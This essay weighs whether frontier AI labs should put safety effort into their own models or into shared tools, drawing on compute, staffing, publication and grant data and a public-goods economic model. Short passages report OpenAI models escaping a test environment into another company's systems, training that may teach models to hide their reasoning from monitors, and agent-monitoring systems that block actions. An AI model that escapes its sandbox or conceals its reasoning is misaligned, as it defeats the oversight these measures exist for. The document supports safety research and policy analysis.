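# Should frontier AI labs spend safety effort on their own models or on the whole field?

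## What the choice is

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each lab employs researchers to keep its models from causing harm, but it has a limited number of them and limited computing power and money for them to use. It can put these resources into making its own models safer or into safety work that other developers and outside researchers can also use. People inside and outside the labs disagree about how to divide them.

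Suppose a lab has ten safety researchers free for the six months before it releases a new model. They could test the model for deception, readiness to help with crimes and similar faults, and retrain it wherever they find problems. Or they could turn the lab's in-house tests into a tool that any developer can run on any model. This would take more than publishing the files, because the tests are likely to depend on the lab's own software and on knowledge its staff have never written down. If the researchers work on the new model, it will probably be safer, but other companies' models will be no safer than before. If they build the tool, the new model will get only the testing that the rest of the staff can manage, but companies that would never have written the tests can start using them.

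Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has faced a version of this choice. Its researchers needed to test alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Writing such tests by hand is slow. Anthropic describes a process in which researchers construct an environment, run the model in it, read the transcripts and aggregate the results. The company's tool Petri automates much of that. A researcher writes short starting instructions, and an "auditor" model then simulates the scenario, exchanges messages with the model under test, makes up tools for it to use, and can roll the conversation back to try a different approach. A "judge" model scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic released Petri as open-source software in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body,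 made Petri a major part of its testing for whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people across the industry will see Petri's results as neutral.

Petri has served both purposes, but the choice remains. Somebody at Anthropic spent time making it work for people outside the company, and could have spent that time on Claude.

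### Own-model work and field-wide work

Own-model work is safety work that mainly benefits a lab's own models. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes OpenAI's approach to this work stage by stage. During research, OpenAI keeps its models in sandboxes, computing environments sealed off from other systems. When staff begin to use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour. When the public gets access, the company adds protections against misuse.

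Four kinds of own-model work come up often. Alignment training changes how a model learns, so that it is less likely to pursue aims nobody intended. For example, Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, suggested in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that a developer could find and remove the cases where training rewarded a model for lying, cheating or seeking power. Safeguards against misuse aim to stop users from doing harm with a model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for instance, make it much harder to "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its restrictions. Monitoring of internal use means tracking what a model does when the lab's own employees use it, and finding out why it did anything bad. Weight security protects the weights, the numbers that a model acquires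 in training and that for practical purposes are the model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's controls. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its network, partly because this makes a large model's weights, which take up a lot of space, slower to steal.

Field-wide work is safety work that other developers, researchers or defenders can use. Defenders here are people who protect computer systems, or the public, against attacks that use AI. Examples of field-wide work include open tools such as Petri and shared tests, which let outsiders compare models when several developers run the same tasks and score them in the same way. *AI labs can boost external safety research* records that Google DeepMind did an early version of this by publishing some of its tests for dangerous capabilities, with materials for reproducing them.

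A lab can also tell others what went wrong in an incident so that they can check for the same fault. OpenAI's models once got out of a test environment and into another company's systems, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* draws lessons from the episode for the whole industry. Finally, a lab can support outsiders directly with grants, free use of its models, mentoring, or deeper access than ordinary customers get, such as a model with the filters off.

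The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices, has separate indicators for the two kinds of work. One covers the controls a company places on its internal use of models, and the other covers its support of independent researchers through mentoring, funding and model access.

### What a lab actually decides

The two kinds of work are easier to separate when grading labs than in practice. Once a lab publishes a method it devised for one model, other labs can use it too. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The method has spread through the whole industry, although, as Karnofsky conceded to 80,000 Hours, some people think it spread because it made models more useful and doubt that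 it has much to do with safety. A more recent and smaller case is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, about the risk a system poses; aviation and nuclear power both use them. The paper gives early guidelines for what a safety case should contain before a lab continues a large training run. OpenAI drew them from its own practice and presumably needed most of that thinking for itself anyway.

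A lab decides what to work on, how much effort to put into making the result usable by others, and what to release. It can make these decisions separately, so it is a little misleading to picture a lab with two budgets, one for itself and one for the world.

Some safety work addresses faults found in only one model, so the fix is of no use to other developers. But jailbreaks affect every developer's models, so a lab that works on them for purely selfish reasons may still produce something its rivals want.

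It is easy to overestimate or underestimate the effort of making work usable by others. In the imaginary lab the test suite already exists, because the lab needed it. Sharing it takes only the extra work of writing instructions for strangers, removing dependencies on in-house software, and answering people who report bugs. If that takes five of the sixty person-months, fifty-five remain for the new model and the lab hardly faces a dilemma, but it faces a real one if the work takes forty. Anthropic's work on Petri suggests that the extra effort does not end on the day of release. For the third version, Anthropic rebuilt the tool so that users can alter the auditor and the model under test separately. It also added a component that runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software of a real product, since models can often tell from artificial details that they are in a test. Both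 changes help outsiders, but the second plainly helps Anthropic too, so even here it is hard to divide the effort between the lab's own models and the field.

A lab releasing safety work can publish a description, the code, the test questions or the results, and it can share them with everyone or with a few partners. Besides money, the lab has to consider whether sharing the work would also spread capabilities. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that work on some safety measures also advances what models can do, so sharing it may help others build more capable models.

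### Public goods, spillovers and the safety tax

A public good is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that others cannot easily be kept from using. Street lighting is the textbook example. A test suite on a public website fits the definition well, because any lab can run it without using it up. Blomquist and colleagues ask how far the definition fits AI safety as a whole.

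Some field-wide work is not a public good, though, which matters when a lab adds up the money and time it would spend. A lab can't give the same grant money or the same hours of mentoring to two research teams. The resulting research may become a public good if somebody publishes it. If three labs share a test only among themselves, they don't use it up, but they can keep a fourth lab from using it.

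A spillover is a benefit of one lab's work that goes to others who did not pay for it. Suppose the imaginary lab releases its test suite, and another developer uses it to catch a dangerous fault before release. The developer and its customers benefit, but the lab gets nothing, except perhaps some goodwill. This is the usual reason for expecting private firms to do too little of such work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this argument to AI safety research, and Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) applies it to companies that supply language models.

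Work on a lab's own models also benefits people outside the lab. If a lab stops its model from helping someone build a weapon, it protects the people the weapon could have harmed, most of whom are not its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. The distinction between own-model and field-wide work is therefore about whose models become safer, or who else can use what the work produces, rather than whether the work is selfish or generous.

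The safety tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up by using a safety measure. A filter that reads every answer before the user sees it takes computing power, adds a delay, and will sometimes block a harmless question. The tax doesn't include the research needed to invent the filter. The inventor pays for that research once, whereas every developer that uses the filter bears the tax for as long as it does so. Because of this tax, other developers may not want a safety measure even if a lab gives it away.

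People disagree about how large the tax has to be. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a company can get very large safety benefits from "very small amounts" of it. He compared the problem to solar power, which needed a lot of research at first and then became competitive on its merits. He works at Anthropic and his wife is its president, so he has a stake in the question, as he acknowledged. In the same conversation, he called it a legitimate concern that competition could leave a lab with nothing to spare for safety.

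### Who the developers are

As of December 2026, the best-known frontier labs are Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes the GPT models) and Google DeepMind (which makes Gemini), all of them American. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) uses xAI's newer name, SpaceXAI, and covers its Grok 4.5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute chose nine leading companies based on an April leaderboard, evidence of continued investment and a wish to cover three continents. The nine were these five American developers, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from Europe.

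Such lists go out of date within months. This one leaves out Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By December 4, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, put the lag of Chinese open-weight models at four months.

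Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. Moonshot put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen family, are also prominent makers of open-weight models. According to Hugging Face data cited in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, Chinese models made up 41 percent of the site's downloads over the preceding year.

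Releasing a model's weights limits what its developer can do for safety afterward. A company that keeps its weights private can watch how people use its model and tighten the safeguards after release. Once the weights are public, users can run the model on their own servers and retrain it for their own purposes. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily, describes this ability purely as an advantage. But the developer cannot monitor those copies or recall them. A rival lab has even less control over them and can only offer tools and methods that the developer, or the people running the copies, may decide to use.

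### Four views

There are four main views about what a lab should do with its ten researchers. A large lab can act on several of them at once, but they differ on where the next free researcher should go.

- A lab should secure its own models first, because those are the models it can inspect, retrain and withhold.
- A lab should build safety measures so cheap and practical that its rivals will copy them, which is one of the strategies Karnofsky laid out to 80,000 Hours.
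- A lab should give resources away, including tools, tests, research money and model access, so that people elsewhere can do safety work it would not or could not do itself.
- A lab should hand shared work to joint or public bodies, an approach close to the collaboration on safety research that *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends and to the common standards that OpenAI has promised to develop with other frontier labs.

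## How the leading labs divide their safety effort

No frontier lab appears to publish how much of its safety effort goes to its own models and how much to the whole field. Several publish related information, such as a share of computing power, a list of papers or the size of a grant. This information leaves out a good deal of safety work, mostly work on a lab's own models, which the lab has little reason to disclose.

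### Computing power

Anthropic has come closest to reporting how it divides its safety effort. In September 2026 it released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20.

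Anthropic cautioned that the 6 percent share of compute does not measure its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A researcher who spends a month reading transcripts, for example, uses hardly any compute. The total also leaves out the computing power that serves customers, and it covers only one week. If a large training run had started that week, the safety share would have fallen even if the amount of safety work had stayed the same. The figure does not separate work on Anthropic's own models from work for the whole field.

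The same release gives some idea of how much own-model work goes unpublished. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems checks what an AI agent is about to do and can block it. The company looked at more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reported. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for a further check. About 50 of those reach a human reviewer. People have to build and run these systems, and very little of that work would appear in a list of papers.

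OpenAI has given a figure for the cost of similar work. Its new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the company's riskiest work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this, so it has chosen to pay this safety tax itself. It also stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, while its staff attacked and strengthened its research systems, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. A two-week delay to a leading model is probably very expensive, but it would not appear as safety spending in a budget.

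An older, more famous and unrelated 20 percent figure comes from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a "Superalignment" team, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to use over four years, but did not explain how it would spread that amount over the period. As OpenAI acquired more chips, a fifth of its 2023 supply became a shrinking share of the total. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

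The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has since proposed minimum compute shares for customers and for "transparent safety research", according to Gan (2026). Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models the economics of a lab dividing its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed-share rules that Gan tested, a lab loses little by committing itself before it knows what the safety technology will look like, unless the safety work also makes models more capable. This mildly supports promises like OpenAI's, provided somebody enforces them. But the model includes only one lab, so it doesn't address whether rivals can use the research. Most of the public argument about safety compute has the same gap, since it concerns how much a lab spends on safety and rarely whose models benefit.

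### Staff

Counting people should in principle work better than counting chips, since a headcount would include researchers who read transcripts, but the labs rarely give numbers. In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026), Parmy Olson wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most. Investment in safety roles looked to her like a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems.

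Olson called her estimate rough, and any such estimate depends heavily on who counts as safety staff. An engineer who stops outsiders from stealing a model's weights does own-model safety work, but probably has "security" in her job title. The person who maintains the sandboxes may have the title "infrastructure engineer". Counting by title will tend to include researchers who publish and miss people like these, so it is likely to understate own-model work.

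In the survey for its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked each company to list its technical safety teams, give the approximate number of full-time technical staff in each, and separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. This division is similar to the one between own-model and field-wide work, but they differ because a lab can keep longer-term research secret or give away a product filter. Five of the nine companies returned the survey. OpenAI named eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta also named teams. Only Z.ai gave a headcount, reporting a "Safety Center" with ten or more technical staff who work on jailbreak prevention, filters and other protections for its own products.

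In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) reviewed leading labs' public job postings in early March for the research group Epoch AI. Research made up 12 percent of the openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. The share for sales and related work had risen over the previous year from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 percent of its total, which implies roughly 700 openings, about 50 of them in research of any kind.

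Denain and Hutcheson have no separate category for safety, so their data gives only an upper limit on how many of the advertised research jobs could be in safety. They also warn that job postings reflect the people a company wants to hire, not the people it already employs, and that one posting may lead to ten hires or none. A company with a large, settled safety team and a new sales department would advertise much the same mix of jobs as one that had lost interest in safety.

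### Published research

The Future of Life Institute counts each company's publications on technical safety. It includes only work that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or from misaligned models. This covers research on how models work internally, how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and models deliberately made misaligned for study, as well as tests for dangerous capabilities. The count excludes capabilities research, papers on hallucination (models making things up) and the model cards that companies issue with new releases. It ends on May 31, 2026, so the 2026 column covers only five months.

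| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to May 31) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three companies account for 114 of the 127 publications. If they keep up the pace of those five months, Anthropic will finish 2026 with about 19, Google DeepMind with 17 and OpenAI with 12. That would be close to last year's figure for Anthropic and an increase for the other two, but the numbers are so small that a few papers either way would change the comparison. The compilers also changed partway through. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a project called AI Lab Watch, compiled the collection up to July 2025. The institute then extended it and added the five companies he had not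 covered.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the share of each lab's output that concerns safety. Its author collected 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, and had one of Google's Gemini models estimate from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. OpenAI's safety share was rising, and DeepMind's was rising slightly. Anthropic's was falling steadily, which the author called the biggest surprise in the data.

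This is consistent with the institute's table, in which Anthropic's yearly count nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. If a company publishes more about safety and much more about its products, the number of safety publications rises while their share falls. The author suggests that the product side of Anthropic may just have become more vocal, but still feels "comfortable concluding" that the company's reputation for safety mostly dates from 2023. The data do not support that conclusion, because the share of blog posts about safety would likely fall at any research group that starts selling a popular product, whatever happens to its safety team.

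The analysis acknowledges its other weaknesses. It counts every item equally, although a post on a company's front page and an entry in a paper index are very different things, and OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for a post than Anthropic does. Preprints would have been a better sample. The analysis describes the institute's index as a much better version of the same exercise.

Neither count captures much of the safety work labs do on their own models. Z.ai, for example, has no qualifying publications in the table, but it says at least ten people work on the safety of its products. Most of what a lab does to secure its models likewise produces no papers. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess the measures companies take to protect their weights, because companies rarely disclose what they spend. Its count also leaves out model cards, which contain the results of a great deal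 of testing that labs do on their own models. Two labs with forty papers each would therefore get the same score even if one had a thousand people guarding its models and the other did almost no internal safety work.

The papers are also an unreliable measure of field-wide work. Some describe a repair to the lab's own models. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded models on their written reasoning in some of its training. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had corrected the affected training and found no clear evidence that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. Other developers can learn from the report, but most of the work presumably went into finding and fixing the fault. Labs also withhold some finished research, so counting papers misses some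 work that others could have used.

### Money, mentoring and access for outsiders

Support for outside researchers is the only kind of field-wide work that is easy to trace, because grant programmes are hard to keep secret. Anthropic pays and mentors outside researchers for four months through its Fellows Program, according to the Future of Life Institute. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also mentor at MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers. Anthropic gives approved researchers API credits for free use of its models, usually worth $1,000, and OpenAI offers credits of up to $1,000. Both give deeper access to only a few outside testers. The institute found no mentoring or grant programme at Meta, although Meta let outside evaluators test versions of its Muse Spark model before release. The institute found no support of any kind for outside safety researchers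 at xAI.

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no mentoring or grants either, but the institute credits them with a form of deep access because they release open-weight models. DeepSeek also releases copies of its models saved partway through training, which are useful to researchers. Counting these releases as support for safety research is slightly odd, since the companies would presumably release their weights for commercial reasons anyway. Still, outside researchers can do things with a downloaded model that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would normally permit with theirs.

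The largest grant the institute confirms from a company's own announcement is the $7.5 million that OpenAI committed to the Alignment Project in February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute created the project, an international fund for independent alignment research. OpenAI also has a $2 million programme for research on AI and mental health, which drew more than 1,000 applications. The grading sheet lists Google DeepMind as having a safety research fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, but this figure is less trustworthy than OpenAI's because the link beside the entry leads to a third-party grants directory rather than to Google.

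These sums are small next to what a leading lab spends on compute. OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. In the first half of the year it took in $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). OpenAI's $7.5 million is less than a tenth of one percent of that spending, and six months of the DeepMind fund would be too, even at the top of its range. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, which is roughly the amount of OpenAI's grant every hour.

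Comparing one company's grants with another's accounts gives only a sense of scale, but a rough estimate of Anthropic's computing for safety work supports the same conclusion. If just a tenth of its first-half compute and infrastructure bill went on research and development, and safety work took 6 percent of that throughout, as it did in that week of July, safety work would have used about $54 million of computing in six months. That is seven times OpenAI's grant, not counting salaries. The tenth is a guess, and some of that computing went into research that Anthropic later published. But grants would be a large part of a leading lab's safety spending only under very different assumptions.

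None of the expense items that EconoTimes reports from the filing is for safety. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic used it to play down its "willingness to pay real costs for safety" because it wanted to look as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, documents written for investors will be a poor source on how labs divide their safety effort.

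The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns a stake in the company that was worth about $130 billion when the company reorganised in October 2025. The Foundation has said it will put $25 billion into health and "AI resilience". In March 2026 it committed to investing at least the first $1 billion within twelve months, with resilience as a core focus. Resilience covers independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, all of which are field-wide work. OpenAI described the plan to the Future of Life Institute as a complement to its own safety work.

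It would be misleading to count that billion as part of OpenAI's own safety effort. The Foundation has not said how it will split the money between resilience and health. And although the wealth comes from OpenAI's success, spending it does not take researchers or chips away from OpenAI's own models. A lab faces the same choice over its ten free researchers whether or not its parent foundation is rich.

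The institute's grades also do not show how companies divide their safety effort between their own models and the whole field. Its panel gives each company a single grade for "existential safety", which combines the company's long-term strategy, controls on internal use, published research and support for outsiders. These have no fixed weights, so strong controls could offset a lack of grants, or vice versa. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies failed.

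### What a lab would have to disclose

Labs have reasons to keep the details of their work private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. The division of safety effort is less sensitive, because a lab could publish totals for each kind of work without describing its methods.

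*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check whether AI companies are keeping to an agreed slowdown. Each company would log every computing job it runs, with the chip-hours used and the type of work, then classify the jobs as capabilities or non-capabilities and publish the totals. To show the split between own-model and field-wide work, the log would also need to record who can use the result of each job. Labs would need matching records of staff time and money, because some safety work takes little compute.

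Filling in that column would take some judgement. Work often starts out private and becomes public later, as Anthropic's testing tool Petri did, so a lab would have to revise old entries when it released something. It would also need a rule for work that serves both purposes. Suppose the imaginary lab spends fifty-five person-months writing tests for its own model and five turning them into a tool for everyone. It could justify reporting either five or sixty months of field-wide work. Five is more informative, because those are the months it would have saved by keeping the tests to itself. The lab would have to publish its rule along with the totals, since a lab that wanted to look generous would prefer to report sixty.

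Somebody outside the lab would also have to check the entries. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not stand up to companies with a strong motive to cheat, and that extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent. That may be accurate enough to verify a slowdown, but it is less useful for a category as small as safety research, which Anthropic estimates took about 6 percent of its research compute. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations the kind of access its internal risk teams have, and to let them monitor figures such as its compute allocation. They would be well placed to check a split between own-model and field-wide work if Anthropic decided to calculate one.

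## Why a lab gains too little from safety work that others can use

Nobody outside the labs knows exactly how they divide their safety effort, but economics gives a reason to expect that they do too little work that others can use. A lab that does such work pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. The size of the shortfall depends on how many others benefit and on what else the lab gains by sharing.

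### How much shared work labs would do separately

Suppose that n identical labs can all use the same kind of safety work, such as tests for deception. Let G be the total amount of this work done by all the labs. Each lab gains v·ln(G), where v is a sum of money that reflects how useful the work is to a lab, and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes each unit of work worth less than the one before, which seems realistic because the first hundred tests will probably catch more faults than the second hundred. The lab that does a unit of work pays its full cost, c.

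Once the labs have done G units between them, one more is worth about v/G to each lab. A lab that considers only its own gain keeps adding units until v/G falls to the unit cost c, at G = v/c. But each unit also helps the other labs. If all n labs decided together, they would count everyone's gains and keep going until nv/G = c, or G = nv/c. This is Samuelson's condition, which the economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1954: a group should keep producing a public good until the last unit costs as much as it is worth to all its members combined. Five labs acting separately therefore do only a fifth of the shared work that would be best for them as a group.

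To illustrate the loss with invented figures, suppose a month of a researcher's time costs $100,000 and v is $1 million. Labs acting separately would stop at ten person-months in total, or two each. An eleventh would be worth about $477,000 to the five labs together but only about $95,000 to any one of them, so no lab would pay for it. The best total for the group is fifty person-months. Each lab would then spend $1 million instead of $200,000 and still end up about $809,000 better off.

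The same arithmetic gives a lab little reason to be generous. If one lab does six person-months instead of two, the others see that the total has passed ten and cut back until it is ten again. The total rises only if the generous lab does more than ten by itself. Real labs don't adjust this smoothly and often won't know what their rivals are working on. Still, a company that expects a good free test suite from Anthropic has less reason to write its own.

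If the labs differ, the one that values shared work most continues until it reaches its own v/c. Another unit is then worth less to each of the other labs than it would cost them, so they do nothing. The leading lab therefore does a fraction of the best amount equal to its share of the total gain. If gains follow market share, a lab with 60 percent of the market would do 60 percent of the best amount on its own. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and incentive to supply a public good whatever anyone else does. They have powerful states in mind, but a dominant lab would be in much the same position.

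So far the sum has included only the labs' gains. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, and when it falls on third parties. For example, when a system produces sexual images of people without their consent, the victims are harmed in ways the developer isn't. If people outside the labs gain as much from shared safety work as the five labs put together, the best total doubles to a hundred person-months and the labs do a tenth of it. If outsiders gain nineteen times as much as the labs, the labs do one percent of the best total. Nobody knows the right multiple, but it is presumably large for a catastrophe that could kill people all over the world.

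### Choosing between the two kinds of work

The formula leaves out a lab's other option, which is to put its researchers to work on its own models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a unit of this work saves the lab $10 million, while a unit of shared work saves that lab and four others $4 million each. The shared work is worth $20 million to the group, twice as much as the work on one lab's models. But each lab compares the $10 million with its own $4 million and chooses to work on its own models.

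If each lab has one unit of work to assign, its total savings depend on what the other four do:

| Savings for one lab, in $ millions | The other four do shared work | The other four do own-model work |
|---|---|---|
| It does shared work | 20 | 4 |
| It does own-model work | 26 | 10 |

A lab saves $6 million more with own-model work in either column. All five therefore choose it, and each saves $10 million when it could have saved $20 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by looking after itself whatever the others do, but all do worse when everyone does so.

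The table also leaves out rivalry. Each unit of shared work a lab does saves its four competitors a total of $16 million. If the lab expects to lose 25 cents for every dollar a rival saves, because the rival can spend that dollar on catching up, the expected loss cancels the lab's own $4 million gain.

Spillovers and rivalry are separate problems. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure the equivalent of each in a model of how fast labs develop AI. In Gan's scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they followed a common rule on how much compute each puts into research, they would take 69 months. The labs hurry partly because each bears only some of the danger that its speed adds, and partly because each wants to beat the others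 to a commercial prize. Averaged over two methods of calculation, the contest for the prize explains 65 percent of the difference in the probability of catastrophe between the two cases if full-speed development is very dangerous, and 44 percent if it is less dangerous.

These percentages are only illustrative. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their compute into research, which partly determines the results. Gan also holds safety effort fixed, so the figures do not apply directly to shared safety work. But if competition matters anywhere near this much, paying labs for the benefits they give others would remove only part of their reason for holding back.

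### Which safety work is a public good

The derivation applies to work that everyone can use at once, such as published knowledge. Blomquist and colleagues note that intellectual property rights may restrict a new safety technique for a while. It eventually tends to influence practice across the field, where researchers have traditionally posted papers and code publicly. Compute, money and staff time are not public goods, since their owner can withhold them and one team's use leaves less for another.

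The derivation therefore leaves out grants, mentoring and free use of a lab's models, except where they lead to published research. It also leaves out tests that only a few labs share, which economists call club goods. A club can require its members to contribute, which deals with free-riding, but it shuts out developers who could have used the tests at no extra cost to anyone.

Even published work takes staff time to use, and Blomquist and colleagues point out that the specialised expertise needed to apply safety practices may be scarce. A developer with two safety engineers will get less out of a free test suite than one with fifty. Assuming that every lab gains equally therefore overstates the value of shared work, at least where the other developers are small.

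Some of the work that a lab does on its own models is also a public good. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what every lab stood to gain, so a lab that prevents one also protects its rivals and can't charge them for it. Each lab therefore has too little reason to secure its own models, as well as too little reason to share its safety work. So a shortfall in shared work is not enough reason for a lab to move researchers from its own models to the field. The lab would also need to know which kind of work has the larger shortfall, and that depends partly on whether the leading lab or the least careful one determines the risk.

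### Research with a high up-front cost

A lab may decline to do useful safety research even when it could keep the results to itself. Imagine a method that costs $30 million to develop and saves a company 50 cents for every customer it protects. A single company serving all 100 million customers in an industry would save $50 million, so it would develop the method. Five companies with 20 million customers each would save only $10 million apiece, so none would develop it alone. If they split the cost, each would pay $6 million and come out ahead. If the method is sure to leak or be published, each company has a further reason to wait for another to pay.

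*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies both arguments to AI. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI and concludes that compulsory insurance could help, so he has an interest in finding a market failure. He distinguishes refining established techniques, which labs do a lot of, from exploratory research, which is expensive at the start and hard to keep private. His examples of young fields with room for exploratory research include controlling AI systems that people don't trust and working out what happens inside a neural network. He thinks we should "strongly suspect" that labs do too little of this research.

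Trout does not think labs neglect safety in general. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, and a company that solved the problem would have a large advantage over its competitors, so companies work hard on it. Preventing rare catastrophes, however, brings no reliable commercial advantage. The argument that labs do too little safety work is therefore strongest for research on catastrophic risks and rather weak for faults that annoy paying customers.

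Trout offers little direct evidence. He cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted to give safety research "more" or "much more" priority. When the question included biased AI as an example of safety research, about as many wanted an increase, but fewer chose "much more". He takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. He may be right, but researchers' opinions cannot show how much a lab should spend, and the survey had no question about whose models should benefit.

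Research on other industries is also inconclusive. If competition discourages investment in protecting outsiders, we would expect companies in concentrated industries to do more to control pollution. Trout cites one study from 1986 that found this pattern and later work that contradicts it.

### Why labs share anything at all

Labs do share safety work, although by this reasoning they should not. Anthropic released Petri, and OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a fund for other people's research. One explanation is that the same work can benefit both the lab and the public, making it what economists call an impure public good. A paper on detecting deception helps every developer that reads it, but the lab that wrote it also gets the credit, which attracts job applications from good researchers.

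Suppose each person-month of shared work also brings the lab $50,000 worth of recruits and goodwill. In the first example, this halves the net cost of sharing from $100,000 to $50,000, and the labs do twenty person-months instead of ten. If the recruits would otherwise have gone to a rival, the labs as a group gain nothing from the hiring, and the best total is still fifty. The private benefit therefore closes a quarter of the gap between ten and fifty. A benefit of $80,000 per person-month would close the gap entirely, and with a larger one the labs would publish more than was useful.

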